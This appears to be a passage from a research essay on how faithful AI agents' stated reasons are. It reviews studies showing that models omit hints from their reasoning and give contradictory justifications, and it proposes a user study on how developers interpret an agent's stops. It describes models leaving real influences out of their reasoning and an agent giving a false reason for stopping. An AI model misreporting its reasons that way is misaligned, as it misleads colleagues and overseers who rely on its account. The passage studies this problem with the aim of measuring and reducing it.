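Reports of reasons are even harder to verify. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so this text is the obvious place to look for the cause of a refusal or a stop. Researchers can test it by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B, and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time.

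Those tests use artificial prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used ordinary ones, asking models both whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of these contradictions reached 13% in one production model but was 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning. The lower rate is encouraging, but a model can avoid contradicting itself and still leave what influenced it out of its reasoning.

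There is evidence that a model's written reasoning affects whether it refuses a request. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) had four models respond repeatedly to the same requests. A model's decision to refuse varied much less when the researchers held its reasoning text fixed than when it wrote new reasoning each time. This doesn't show which sentence in the reasoning mattered, or that a reader could identify it.

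People seem to be bad at identifying which earlier sentence in an AI's reasoning a later one depends on. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted single sentences from two models' reasoning about simple maths problems and recorded whether a later sentence changed. They then asked 80 people with university degrees which of four earlier sentences the later one depended on. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The deletions often changed only what the model wrote next and not its answer, so the result is weaker evidence about whether people can identify the reasons for a decision.

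In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models 50 times from each step of their reasoning and counted how often the models reached the same answer as before. In one geometry problem, two steps in which the model considered that it might have made an error looked equally important, but one left the chance of reaching the final answer unchanged and the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read the text were only partly able to identify the important steps.

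How much a false reason matters depends on how a colleague uses it. Suppose an agent writes that it stopped because 214 records have no matching copy, but it actually stopped because the command exceeded a size limit. If the records do lack copies, the colleague still shouldn't delete them. But if the colleague spends the afternoon repairing them so that the agent will resume, the agent still won't. A false reason therefore mainly harms people's ability to predict what the agent will do next.

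Designers can avoid part of the problem when a fixed rule stops an agent, because the program that applies the rule can identify it exactly and write the message without asking the model. When the model decides to stop instead, its reason needs testing. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the factors a model cites with the factors that change its answer when researchers alter them. *Position* (2026) goes further and proposes training models so that their behaviour matches the reasons they give. Until such tests are routine for agents, a colleague can rely on a message for facts they can check, and should treat the agent's account of its motives as a reasonable guess.

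### A proposed experiment

The proposed design below would test whether people who didn't give an agent its task can read its safety actions. The numbers are illustrative.

Participants are developers who join a small shared project with a code repository, a database and a team channel. Each has their own feature to finish, which needs the new customer table. Somebody else has asked an agent to move the records, and participants can't see that person's session. Partway through, the agent stops for one of four reasons:

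| Why the agent stopped | What the participant should do | The costly mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Some old records have no matching copy | Leave the table alone and tell the developer | Finish the move by hand and delete the records |
| It needs the developer's approval | Tell the developer that a request is waiting | Start a second agent on the same job |
| It has reached a usage limit | Wait for the limit to reset | Restart the move and duplicate records |
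| It has crashed | Tell the developer that it needs restarting | Keep waiting |

The agent replays a recorded run and stops at scripted points, so the researchers know the true cause of each stop. Each participant sees all four stops, in varying order and on different tables, and belongs to one of four groups. The first group sees only the half-moved table. The second also sees a timestamped notice that the agent has paused. The third is told about the pause, the true reason for it and what will restart the agent. The fourth sees equally clear messages, but one gives a false reason, and the researchers tell that group so afterwards.

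The main result is the share of people in each group who make the serious mistake. The researchers record this before asking any questions, because a question about the agent would prompt people to think about it. Participants then explain in their own words what the agent was doing and why, and predict what it will do next. They also predict whether it would stop before overwriting records (the correct answer is no). To measure how quickly people understand the agent's behaviour, a separate group could watch recordings of the same screens and press a key as soon as they know why the agent stopped.

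The study would have to be much larger than most of those above. It would need about 80 people in each of four groups, or 320 in all, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the mistake rate from 40% to 20% at one kind of stop.

The group with false reasons would show how accurate messages have to be before they are worth having. Suppose people make the costly mistake 40% of the time with no message, 20% with a true reason and 70% with a false one. If a share f of the messages is false, messages reduce mistakes overall as long as:

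$$0.2(1 - f) + 0.7f < 0.4$$

This holds when f is below 0.4, so with these numbers, even fairly unreliable messages would help. If a false reason led to the mistake every time, the limit would fall to 0.25. It would fall further if mistakes made with false confidence did more damage, for example because people hadn't made a backup.

People in an experiment expect something to happen, and four stops in one session would make them more watchful than they are at work. The researchers could spread the project over two weeks and let the agent finish several jobs without incident before its first stop.
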